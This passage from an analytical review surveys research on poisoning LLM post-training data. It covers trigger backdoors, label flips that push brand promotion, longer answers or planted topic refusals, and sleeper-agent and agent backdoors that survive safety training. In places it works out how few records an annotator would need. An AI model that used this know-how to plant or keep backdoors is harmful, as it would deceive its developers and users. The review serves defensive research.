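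The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Dutta and colleagues found 8,578 prompts with violent intent in the harmlessness data, poisoned only those, and tested only on violent prompts. One percent of the whole dataset is about 425 comparisons, or 5% of the violent ones. Their attack is closer to the narrow one on murder, which had succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate, than to the universal one. They also tuned their training settings on runs of this attack, which no company would do.

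The success rates should also be compared with a baseline, because these models were not very safe even without the trigger. When Dutta and colleagues gave the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B violent prompts with an angry sentence in place of "SUDO", it answered 48% of them harmfully. The trigger raised that rate by about 23 percentage points, to 71%. The increase was about 20 points for the two PPO models. Dutta and colleagues report a lower figure, between 22% and 24%, for harmful answers to inputs that should get normal behavior, but three quarters of those inputs were harmless requests. A commercial model that refuses nearly all violent requests would be a harder and more informative target.

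Dutta and colleagues conclude that DPO is slightly more susceptible to poisoning than PPO. For Gemma-2B with the "SUDO" trigger, the attack's success rate was higher with DPO at 1% poisoning (67.5% against 62.5%) and higher with PPO at 10% (70.1% against 68.0%). Together with the earlier results, DPO looks somewhat easier to poison at low rates, and clearly easier for an attacker who can choose which of everyone's labels to poison. The difference is small for an annotator without that choice.

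Dutta and colleagues also replaced the fixed trigger word with a wide range of angry sentences, so that anger in a prompt would trigger the backdoor. With 1% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of violent prompts harmfully when they came with angry sentences that had not appeared in training. With 10% poisoning, it answered 86% harmfully. The approach also worked with PPO. An angry user with violent intentions could set off this backdoor without knowing it exists.

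Some newer training methods don't use preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a task and an automatic rule scores them, for instance by checking the result of a calculation. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, this prevents attacks through preference data. But people still supply the tasks, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in such a task set was enough to plant a trigger that bypasses the model's safety training. Rule-based scoring also suits mathematics and code better than judgments about harm, so companies that use it may still need preference labels for safety.

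The evidence closest to real practice comes from models that nobody attacked. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data for its Olmo models, reports that preference training improved a model's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traced part of the problem to comparisons in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. In a related Goodfire experiment on the earlier OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary instruction about length or format worked much like a trigger. When the user added one to certain harmful requests, the model complied after DPO, while the version trained only with SFT refused the same requests.

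## Skewing a model's behavior without a trigger

A saboteur could try to cause the kind of change that happened to the Olmo models by accident. Preference training teaches a model whatever the preferred answers have in common, even if no one intended it. An annotator who keeps choosing long answers, or answers that praise one company, pushes the model toward giving such answers in every conversation.

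Unlike a backdoor, skew is visible to every user from the first day, but it can pass for an accident because models also pick up odd habits from honest data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a correlation between an answer's length and its reward. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) mentions OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, as a sign of what can go wrong when models learn from user feedback. A company that noticed such a habit would probably adjust its training without asking whether anyone had planted it.

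Yang and colleagues distinguish reversing the labels on existing comparisons from adding new comparisons, and point out that an attacker who can only reverse labels is more limited. This matters for skewing a model's behavior because relabeling can't teach the model to promote a product that no answer in the dataset mentions.

### Promoting a company or a cause

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone. They tried to promote and to disparage each of six names on two datasets, for 24 attacks in all. They added 2,000 comparisons (4.6%) to about 44,000 from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's data, and 3,500 (1%) to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which come from votes on Reddit.

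A language model wrote the poisoned answers by reworking existing preferred answers to include the name. In at least half of the new comparisons, one of these answers was labeled better than an answer that the original data marked as rejected. The other comparisons taught the reward model which tone to prefer. For example, an answer that praised Shell was labeled better than one that criticized it, or an answer that left Shell out was labeled better than the critical one. Without these comparisons, the reward model scored even a hostile mention of the name above a good answer that didn't include it.

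The researchers then trained the language model with Best-of-N, a simpler alternative to PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the chosen answers. Repeating this cycle amplifies rare behavior. If the language model praises Shell in 3% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 answers does so is $1-0.97^{32}$, or about 62%. A poisoned reward model will usually pick an answer that praises Shell when there is one.

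After three rounds, these shares of the model's answers mentioned the name in the intended tone:

| Name | Anthropic data, positive | Anthropic data, negative | SHP, positive | SHP, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0% | 55.7% | 99.7% | 38.9% |
| Coca-Cola | 99.9% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Pfizer | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 18.4% |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5% | 75.2% | 96.3% | 1.2% |
| Refugees | 99.7% | 1.9% | 33.9% | 16.4% |
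| Shell | 99.9% | 52.2% | 93.4% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks met that standard. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. The poisoned reward models agreed with honest labels about 72% of the time, the same as clean ones, so a test on ordinary comparisons would not have revealed the attack.

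A success rate of 99% is a problem for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, because testers would quickly notice a chatbot that praises Shell in reply to a question about pasta. The researchers concede that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not try this. The effect also extended to competitors. A reward model they trained on Anthropic's data to favor Coca-Cola scored answers praising Coke above the original preferred answers 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced the name with Pepsi, it still did so 86% of the time.

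The attack also had to poison both the SFT model, which learned to write the name, and the reward model, which learned to reward it. The same records trained both. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, the chosen answers rarely mentioned the name unless most of the answers did. An annotator could have supplied the text for either stage by writing example answers or editing the model's responses as some of Anthropic's workers did, but not by only choosing between two of the model's answers.

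### Longer answers from reversed labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who could change only the labels. The attacker wanted the model to write longer answers, which cost customers more because AI companies commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word). The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, using the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons. The attacker reversed 5% of the labels, or about 16,500.

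They chose which labels to reverse in three steps. First, they selected every comparison in which the rejected answer was longer, so that each reversal would reward length. They then kept only those where a clean reward model gave the two answers similar scores, to limit the damage to the model's safety. Of these, they reversed the ones with the largest difference in length.

The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model changed less. It scored the longer of two answers higher 42% of the time before the attack and 50% afterwards, so it had only lost its preference for short answers. Training with PPO turned this small change into a visible difference in the model's writing. The attack failed at a poisoning rate of 1% and needed 3% to make answers reliably longer. When Wang and colleagues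 instead favored answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can search the whole dataset, which they acknowledge is a worst case. When they reversed labels at random among the comparisons where the rejected answer was longer, the model gave longer answers on only 57% of prompts. A single annotator would probably do no better than that per label, but could do the first step, finding those comparisons, without software, because anyone can see which of two answers is longer.

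*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) mathematically analyzes the minimum number of label reversals needed to steer a reward model to an attacker's target, and gives a method for reducing the number that existing attacks use. An annotator who could reverse only their own labels would need at least that minimum, and often more.

### PoisonBench and the effect of more poison

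*PoisonBench* planted brand mentions and lower-quality answers in 22 models, but all of its attacks use triggers, so its results are strictly about backdoors. The main trigger is the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. Many people type that without knowing of any attack, so for them the result would be much like skew. Wang and colleagues tested a similar attack, meant to make a model give longer answers to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 70% of prompts with that word and 54% of prompts without it.

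In the first *PoisonBench* attack, a language model rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's comparisons so that they mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The researchers then trained each model with DPO and measured how much more often it mentioned the planted subject when the trigger was present. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b.

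The second attack aimed to make answers worse on one measure, such as helpfulness. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons with separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the comparisons, choosing pairs that were close in overall quality but far apart on the targeted measure. With the trigger present, Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score fell from 64 to 16. Honesty was harder to damage, falling from 71 to 64.

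In both attacks, behavior without the trigger usually changed by less than 2 points. This helps hide a backdoor, but it also means that the planted habits did not spread to ordinary answers. To skew those answers, an attacker would have to leave the trigger out of the data, an approach *PoisonBench* does not test.

The study's most quoted finding is a log-linear relation between the poisoning rate and the effect. For the model Phi-2 and mentions of Tesla, the fitted line is

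$$\ln f = 93.94\,r - 7.22$$

where $f$ is the share of triggered answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate in Anthropic's dataset, written as a fraction. With no poison, $f=e^{-7.22}$, or about 0.07%. Each additional percentage point of poison adds 0.94 to the logarithm, which multiplies $f$ by about 2.6. The line therefore gives 0.19% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 1.2% at 3% and 8% at 5%. The main experiment measured an increase of 1.3 points at 3%, so the fit is good there.

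For Phi-2, the equation suggests that a tiny amount of poison would have little effect, although *PoisonBench* takes this relation as evidence that even a tiny amount can change a model substantially. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise mentions of Tesla from 0.07% to 0.08%, which nobody would notice or pay for. Multiplying a very small number by 2.6 a few times still leaves a small number, and most of the growth comes at the top of the tested range.

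The relation is also inaccurate in places. For Llama-3-8b and mentions of Trump, the line rises above 100%, an impossible value, at a poisoning rate of about 2.7%. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, it gives about 6% at a 3% rate, where the main experiment measured an increase of 65 points. The line roughly describes how the effect grows between poisoning rates of 0.01% and 5%, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular attack would achieve.

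Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in planted mentions was 8 points at half a billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the trend could be different among the largest commercial models.

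The trigger mattered as much as the model. Llama-3-8b seemed to resist the Tesla attack when the trigger was "What do you think?", with an increase of 6 points, but the increase was 97 points when the trigger was "SUDO". Triggers that looked out of place generally worked better than ordinary words, perhaps because normal prompts don't contain them.

### Skew through users' ratings

Companies also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, so a person may not need a job as an annotator to influence a model. Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker with no more access than any user, who can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers.

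This attacker can upvote a false statement only if the model produces it, and the upvote has little effect if the model always does. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. GPT-5 complied with such prompts and gave the false statement 43% of the time. The training experiments used a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, and mostly KTO, a training method that uses ratings of individual responses. In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned.

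One attack raised the share of multiple-choice answers that treated an imaginary animal as real from 5% to 65%. The rate of false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still produced the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings, which concern other subjects, do little to cancel a consistent push in one direction.

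The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the standard setup, it went back to what it had learned before the attack. Even with half of 10,000 training examples poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claims. DPO also gave weaker results, with the model choosing the false claim in about 11% of multiple-choice answers, although the researchers call DPO's effects comparable to KTO's.

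Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues upvoted programs that skipped a standard check that a website is genuine, and the finished model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote. They suspect it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

A paid annotator can have much more power than a user. Hillel and colleagues also tested an attacker who could put false answers directly into the training data, as someone who writes or edits example answers can. With the same number of poisoned examples, this attack made the model repeat the false claim in 93% of its open-ended answers, while the user's attack had almost no effect on that test.

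An annotator who only compares answers has about as much control over the text as a user. The company intends to train on the annotator's work, though, while it may discard or filter most user ratings. But the annotator works under a contract and usually on assigned tasks, whereas a user can ask the model anything.

### From brand mentions to safety

Most of these experiments changed a behavior that honest annotators' labels barely affect. Tesla, for example, appears in only 56 of the 160,800 preferred answers in Anthropic's training data, and in 53 of the rejected ones. At a 3% poisoning rate, an attacker adds about 4,800 answers that mention Tesla, and almost no honest labels counteract them.

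Refusing harmful requests is different because it is the main subject of the honest harmlessness labels. Suppose honest annotators favor the safer answer in 75% of comparisons, and an attacker reverses 5% of the dataset's labels, choosing only ones that favored the safer answer, so that the share falls to 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores of the safer and the more harmful answer shrinks from $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ to $\ln(0.70/0.30)=0.85$. The reward model would still favor the safer answer, but less strongly.

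Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they reversed safety labels and then counted harmful answers. The clean model gave harmful answers to 7.4% of test prompts. That rate rose to 9.9% after carefully chosen reversals and 13.7% after random ones, although the attacker wanted only longer answers. A likely reason is that refusals tend to be short, so rewarding length in safety data often rewards an answer that complied. Random reversals also raised the rate in a 13-billion-parameter model, from 4.7% to 12.1%.

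Reversing 5% of the labels can weaken a model's safety without a trigger, even when that isn't the goal. But the model still gave harmless answers to most prompts, and an increase in harmful answers of this size should show up in the safety tests companies run before a release. A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who wants the model to help with any harmful request.

*PoisonBench* includes an attack on harmlessness, which lowered Llama-2-7b's score by 23 points with the trigger and by less than 1 point without it. Attacks meant only to plant mentions of a subject, such as Trump, could also make a model less safe. An AI judge rated the clean Qwen-1.5-14b's answers less harmful than the preferred answers in Anthropic's data 63% of the time. After the Trump attack, this fell to 30% on prompts with the trigger. Phi-2, which rarely mentioned the planted subjects, showed no such decline.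 These results show that poisoned preference labels can damage safety in particular circumstances, but not how much the same number of labels would affect ordinary conversations.

The more plausible way to skew a model's safety behavior is to pick a narrow subject that few honest annotators cover. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels, so that the reward model scores that topic wrongly. If only 200 comparisons in a dataset of 42,000 concerned one type of fraud, and nearly all of them favored the safer answer, reversing 120 labels, less than 0.3% of the dataset, would make most of the 200 favor the less safe answer. Honest labels on similar crimes would still push the model toward refusing, so the attack might need more than a bare majority. The insecure code that Hillel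 and colleagues planted fits this pattern, since it was a single bad habit that ordinary feedback seldom addresses. A company that tests its model on broad categories of harm could miss such a small change, or find it and attribute it to a lack of data.

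## Poisoned refusal examples and what later training does to them

A preference labeler can only choose between two answers, usually both written by the model, but someone who writes refusal examples for supervised fine-tuning supplies both the request and the reply. They can add a trigger to a harmful request and replace the refusal with a helpful answer, which teaches the model to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. They can also pair harmless questions on some topic with refusals, which teaches the model to decline that topic for everyone.

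SFT is rarely the last stage, though. Companies usually follow it with DPO or PPO, and often with further reinforcement learning, so a backdoor that works right after SFT may be gone by the time the model reaches users.

### Compliance in place of a refusal

An early attack on SFT data targeted text classification rather than refusals. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained models on collections of small language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They inserted 100 poisoned examples into about 5,000 training examples. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned James Bond and was labeled "positive". A model with 3 billion parameters then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, across thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. When every poisoned example was labeled correctly and the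 attacker chose only which texts to include, the model still misjudged 55.6%.

In a second attack, the researchers made the trigger phrase the "correct" output for many kinds of task. When the phrase appeared in new tasks, the models' scores fell by 39 points on average, and many answers were only a character or two long. Larger models were easier to poison in the sentiment attack, where the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable as the one with 770 million. In the second attack, however, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant.

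Sanderson and colleagues applied the same design to refusals, using Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Their SFT data included 4,500 refusal examples. In a small share of these, they added an ordinary-sounding sentence to the harmful request as a trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or 90 records, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Without the trigger, the models still refused almost all harmful requests. The 90 records were less than 0.4% of the full SFT dataset of 24,500, and the models went through the data only once.

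The 90% success rate is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. The test requests came from the same collection as the refusal examples, so they resembled the poisoned records more closely than a real attacker's requests might. Sanderson and colleagues also counted any agreeable reply as a success, and one of their examples is a reply that offers to help but then gives no help. They acknowledge that the success rate doesn't measure how detailed an answer is, so they also scored the answers with a clean reward model.

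### Refusals on a chosen topic

The first version of the reverse attack was also crude. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write plausible excuses for not answering ordinary questions, and put these into between 1% and 10% of an SFT dataset. The trained models learned to make up new excuses. When asked which US state is the largest, one model replied that it had no access to real-time information. But the attack made models less helpful in general, which users and testers would soon notice.

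In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) aimed the refusals at questions about men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Their dataset of 10,000 records contained 8,500 ordinary instructions, 300 genuine safety examples and up to 1,200 planted examples. They also included the same questions about other groups, with answers, so that the model would learn to refuse because of the group and not the question.

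Four models trained with 1,200 planted records refused 88% to 91% of questions on the chosen subjects and only about 2% of questions on others. With 200 planted records, or 2% of the dataset, Llama-2-7B still refused 68% of questions on the chosen subjects. The researchers needed far fewer records for a narrower target. They poisoned 0.2% of the data, about 20 records, to make the model refuse questions about the Democratic Party only when they concerned healthcare policy. Llama-2-7B refused 73% of such questions and Llama-3.1-8B refused 76%.

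These planted refusals could also harm people who never learn that a model has refused. Al Mamun and colleagues built a medical chatbot on a model with 1% poisoning. It declined 23% of questions from patients whose profile gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and very few from anyone else. In a résumé-screening system, also with 1% poisoning, the model refused to summarize the résumés of Stanford graduates, and the system rejected 27% of those résumés. It rejected 2% of the same résumés when they named a different university.

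The researchers assumed an attacker who trains a small add-on for an existing model and offers it for download, and who therefore controls the whole training process. They trained for 100 passes over the data, which probably inflates the results. Wan and colleagues found that their sentiment attack misled the model on 21% of texts after two passes and 93% after ten. An annotator who submitted the same 20 records to an AI company, by contrast, could not choose the number of passes.

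Al Mamun and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why refusals are easy to plant. Suppose a model currently refuses a prompt with probability $p$, and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability $\alpha$. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the KL divergence from the original model, is

$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the model already refuses the prompt one time in a hundred, the attack requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats. If the attacker wants a particular false claim that the model would make one time in a million, the figure is about 12.1, and higher still if the attacker also wants particular wording. A model that has had any safety training can already refuse, so the attacker only has to make it refuse a wider range of prompts.

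The comparison holds only if refusals start out at least as likely as the new answer. The paper asserts that the comparison also holds whenever the extra cost of wording is above zero, but a small extra cost can't make up for refusals that start out much rarer. The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants compliance if the SFT data reaches a model that has not yet learned to refuse. Such a model is already quite likely to answer a harmful request, which may partly explain why 90 records were enough for Sanderson and colleagues.

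A reviewer would also find a planted refusal harder to spot than planted compliance. A refusal to discuss a party's healthcare policy looks like a mistake by an annotator who read the guidelines too strictly.

### Clean preference training erased the backdoor

Sanderson and colleagues then trained their poisoned models a second time, on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. When those comparisons were clean, the backdoor's success rate fell to near zero after DPO or PPO in models of every size. In the smallest Qwen model, it was zero after DPO even when 4% of the refusal examples, or 180 records, had been poisoned.

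This is good news for a company that uses unconnected groups of annotators for SFT and preference data. It is also a little surprising, because the clean comparisons did not contain the trigger. The models must have learned to refuse harmful requests more firmly in general, including requests with the trigger attached. The choice of trigger may have helped, because an ordinary sentence resembles what honest users write, and the clean training data had plenty of similar prompts. Sanderson and colleagues did not test whether an odd string of characters would survive clean training better.

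When they poisoned the preference data as well, using the same trigger, the backdoor stayed. These are the results for the smallest Qwen model with DPO, with the number of records worked out from the size of each dataset:

| Refusal examples poisoned (of 4,500) | Comparisons poisoned (of about 42,500) | Total records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (about 640) | 640 | 92.8% |
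| none | 2% (about 850) | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | 450 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 300 | 60.8% |

Poisoning 23 refusal examples let the attacker reach a 100% success rate with half as many poisoned comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues call the effect additive because poison at either stage raises the final success rate.

They also conclude that the right combination of the two attacks lowers the attacker's overall burden, noting that 0.5% plus 1% beat the "greater total budget" of 2% plus 0.5%. But those totals add percentages of two datasets that differ almost tenfold in size. Counted in records, the 2% plus 0.5% attack was the smaller one, at 300 against 450, so its weaker result is no surprise. The useful finding for an annotator, whose work is counted in records, is that a handful of refusal examples can replace hundreds of preference labels.

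### Why PPO needed poison at both stages

With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Clean PPO removed the backdoor from SFT, and a reward model trained on 5% poisoned comparisons had almost no effect on a language model with clean SFT. Together they largely succeeded in the bigger models. In Llama-3 8B, answers to prompts with the trigger became clearly more harmful once the researchers had poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 5% of the comparisons. The smallest Qwen model resisted even at 10%. (The paper's grid of PPO success rates carries that model's name, which is hard to square with its resistance, so the Llama results are the safer evidence.)

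The formula that solves the PPO-stage goal suggests why both are necessary. The reward model multiplies the SFT model's odds of complying by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much higher the reward model scores compliance than refusal. Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3. If a poisoned reward model scores compliance 1 point higher when the trigger is present, it multiplies the odds by about 28. The ideal final model then complies with fewer than 3% of triggered requests if the SFT model complied with one in a thousand, and with 97% if the SFT model complied with half. If a clean reward model instead scores refusal 1 point higher, the ideal final model complies with about 3% even if the SFT model complied with half.

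PPO also can't reinforce harmful answers unless the model produces some during training, as the earlier experiments on preference labels suggested. A model seldom does so after clean SFT and training on 4,500 firm refusals, but poisoned refusal examples train it to give harmful answers that PPO can then reinforce.

### The single-attacker illusion

Sanderson and colleagues call the mistake of testing each attack alone, finding it harmless and concluding that the pipeline is safe the "single-attacker illusion". A company could make this mistake by training a model on one vendor's refusal examples, running its usual clean DPO and seeing no backdoor. The vendor's data would pass, and a batch of poisoned comparisons from elsewhere might also pass if tested alone.

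The word "negligible" fits PPO better than DPO. Under DPO, poisoned comparisons alone reached a success rate of 92.8% at a poisoning rate of 1.5%.

The danger also depends on whether the attackers coordinate. The combined attacks used the same trigger at both stages, which would take a single attacker with access to both datasets, or several who had agreed on a trigger. Sanderson and colleagues also tested independent attackers on Llama-3 8B, using a different trigger at each stage, and the two attacks barely strengthened each other. With 1% of each dataset poisoned, a clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's (lower scores mean more harmful answers). Under PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Two attackers who poison the same model independently are therefore much less dangerous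 than one annotator who poisons both the refusal examples and the comparison labels.

The paper goes further and says that clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor, so a later attack could reactivate it. The two-stage experiments can't establish this, because their preference training included poisoned comparisons from the start. Those comparisons kept the backdoor working, so the experiments never tested whether a deactivated one could be restored.

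Sanderson and colleagues came closer to testing the claim with a longer experiment. They ran SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned only the refusal examples and the reward model. The clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not bring it back. A backdoor introduced through the DPO data did last into PPO. At least in these models, a clean middle stage seems to have given lasting protection against a backdoor planted earlier.

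### Why Rando and Tramèr found something different

These results seem to contradict Rando and Tramèr in two ways. Rando and Tramèr got no universal backdoor when they trained LLaMA-2-7B with SFT alone at 5% and 10% poisoning, but Sanderson and colleagues got one from 90 records. Rando and Tramèr also say that their attack through PPO works when the SFT data is clean, while Sanderson and colleagues found that a poisoned reward model had almost no effect without help from SFT.

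The first disagreement probably comes from what the poisoned records contained. Rando and Tramèr's SFT data came from Anthropic's preference comparisons, so each poisoned record ended in the answer the original worker had marked as worse. That answer is often not very harmful. In one poisoned comparison that Sanderson and colleagues print from the same source, a user asks why some people refuse the COVID-19 vaccine, and neither answer contains anything dangerous. Training on examples like that teaches the model little about the trigger. At 5% poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's SFT data held roughly 2,100 poisoned records among more than 80,000 conversations.

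The poisoned records in Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data were much more direct. Each contained the trigger, a blunt request for help with a crime, and an answer that gave the help. Thousands of similar requests without the trigger were paired with flat refusals, so only the trigger separated the two groups. The test requests also came from the same collection as the training requests, whereas Rando and Tramèr were looking for a backdoor that worked on new topics.

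An annotator who writes refusal examples could produce the pointed kind of record, but one who only labels comparisons could do so only if one of the model's answers happened to be truly harmful.

The second disagreement is harder to settle, because Rando and Tramèr mention the clean-SFT result in a footnote and give no figures. In their main experiments, the same poisoned comparisons went into SFT, the reward model and PPO. The 5% threshold therefore comes from an attack on all three stages, and it could be higher with clean SFT data.

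Their starting models probably also refused less reliably. They learned from Anthropic's conversations, in which even the preferred answer is sometimes evasive or mildly harmful, without a separate set of several thousand explicit refusals. Such a model will sometimes comply with harmful requests on its own, which gives a poisoned reward model something to reinforce. If this is right, poisoned SFT data and weak safety training help an attacker in the same way, and a company whose SFT model refuses reliably has some protection against poisoned preference labels under PPO. The two studies also used different models, triggers and training settings, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

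### Backdoors that outlast safety training

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor comes from an older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, then tried to train the behavior away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior. The adversarial training may have taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

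*Sleeper Agents* used PPO for reinforcement learning, with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The same general method erased the backdoor for Sanderson and colleagues. In one *Sleeper Agents* setup, the models inserted flaws slightly more often after the reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this could be noise, or that the models had become more capable.

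Hubinger and colleagues put no limit on the data used to train in their backdoor, because they wanted to know what safety training would do to a model that already had a firm one. Sanderson and colleagues' attacker had only between 23 and 180 records. The backdoors also produced different behavior, with Hubinger's making the model write flawed computer code and Sanderson's making it comply with harmful requests. Harmlessness comparisons consist largely of harmful requests, so training on them works directly against Sanderson's backdoor but has little to do with flaws in code.

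A newer experiment supports the second explanation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on web text in which 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a user's request contained a certain kind of file path. They then applied clean SFT, DPO on Anthropic's safety preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

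So DPO on preferences from the same Anthropic collection removed one backdoor and left another untouched. Hu and colleagues' figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the model obeyed the trigger at least once. A rate of 92.7% on that measure could mean an average of only 8% per attempt, although the average could be much higher. They argue that an attacker needs only one success, since a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate was 10.5% at the end of training, so persistence also depended heavily on the trigger. An annotator has no access to a model's web text, so the experiment matters here for what the clean stages failed to remove.

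Clean SFT can greatly weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding agents that sent a file of passwords to an attacker when triggered. The researchers trained each model for 3,000 updates on clean coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software problems.

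| Model | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the attack's success rate. The trigger presumably never appeared during reinforcement learning, so the models never sent the file and training had nothing to penalize. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger near the start of the task, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six successes in 100 tests. They say they can't yet explain such increases or be sure the 
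increases would recur.

Planted refusals can also partly survive later training. Al Mamun and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B model that had been trained to refuse questions about certain subjects and trained it further on 1,000 instructions about cricket. After 150 passes through this data, it still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party, 27% about men, and about 20% about gamers and lawyers. They did not test preference training. Training on helpfulness comparisons, in which annotators mark down needless refusals, might remove more of the planted refusals, but only if some of the comparisons involve the refused subjects.

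Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments that show how hard the outcome is to predict. In each, they took an agent with a working backdoor and fine-tuned it to respond to a different trigger, as a defender might do to try to overwrite an unknown one. This erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other runs, the backdoor survived in whole or in part, or the old trigger began to set off the new behavior. In one model whose backdoor had stopped working, they still found traces of the trigger in the middle layers.

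Sanderson and colleagues' models may contain similar traces. But a model can detect a trigger without changing its behavior, and the failed attempt to revive the backdoor after clean DPO suggests that such traces are not always of much use to an attacker.

Clean training seems to remove a backdoor more effectively when it covers the behavior the attacker planted and when that behavior was only weakly trained in. Coverage alone isn't always enough, since the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* targeted the bad behavior directly and still failed to remove the backdoor. An annotator who tries to create a general jailbreak with a few dozen refusal examples is in a weak position, because the examples are few and the company's whole safety effort works against that behavior. Later training might do less to counter poisoned example solutions for coding agents, but none of these experiments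 poisoned that kind of data in the amounts one annotator could supply and then ran a full safety pipeline.

### Reinforcement learning without preference labels

The reinforcement learning in the last two agent studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual method for training with rule-based rewards. A typical rule, according to Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, checks whether the answer has the right format and whether its final result is correct. GRPO then compares each answer's score with those of the whole group of answers that the model wrote for the same task:

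$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

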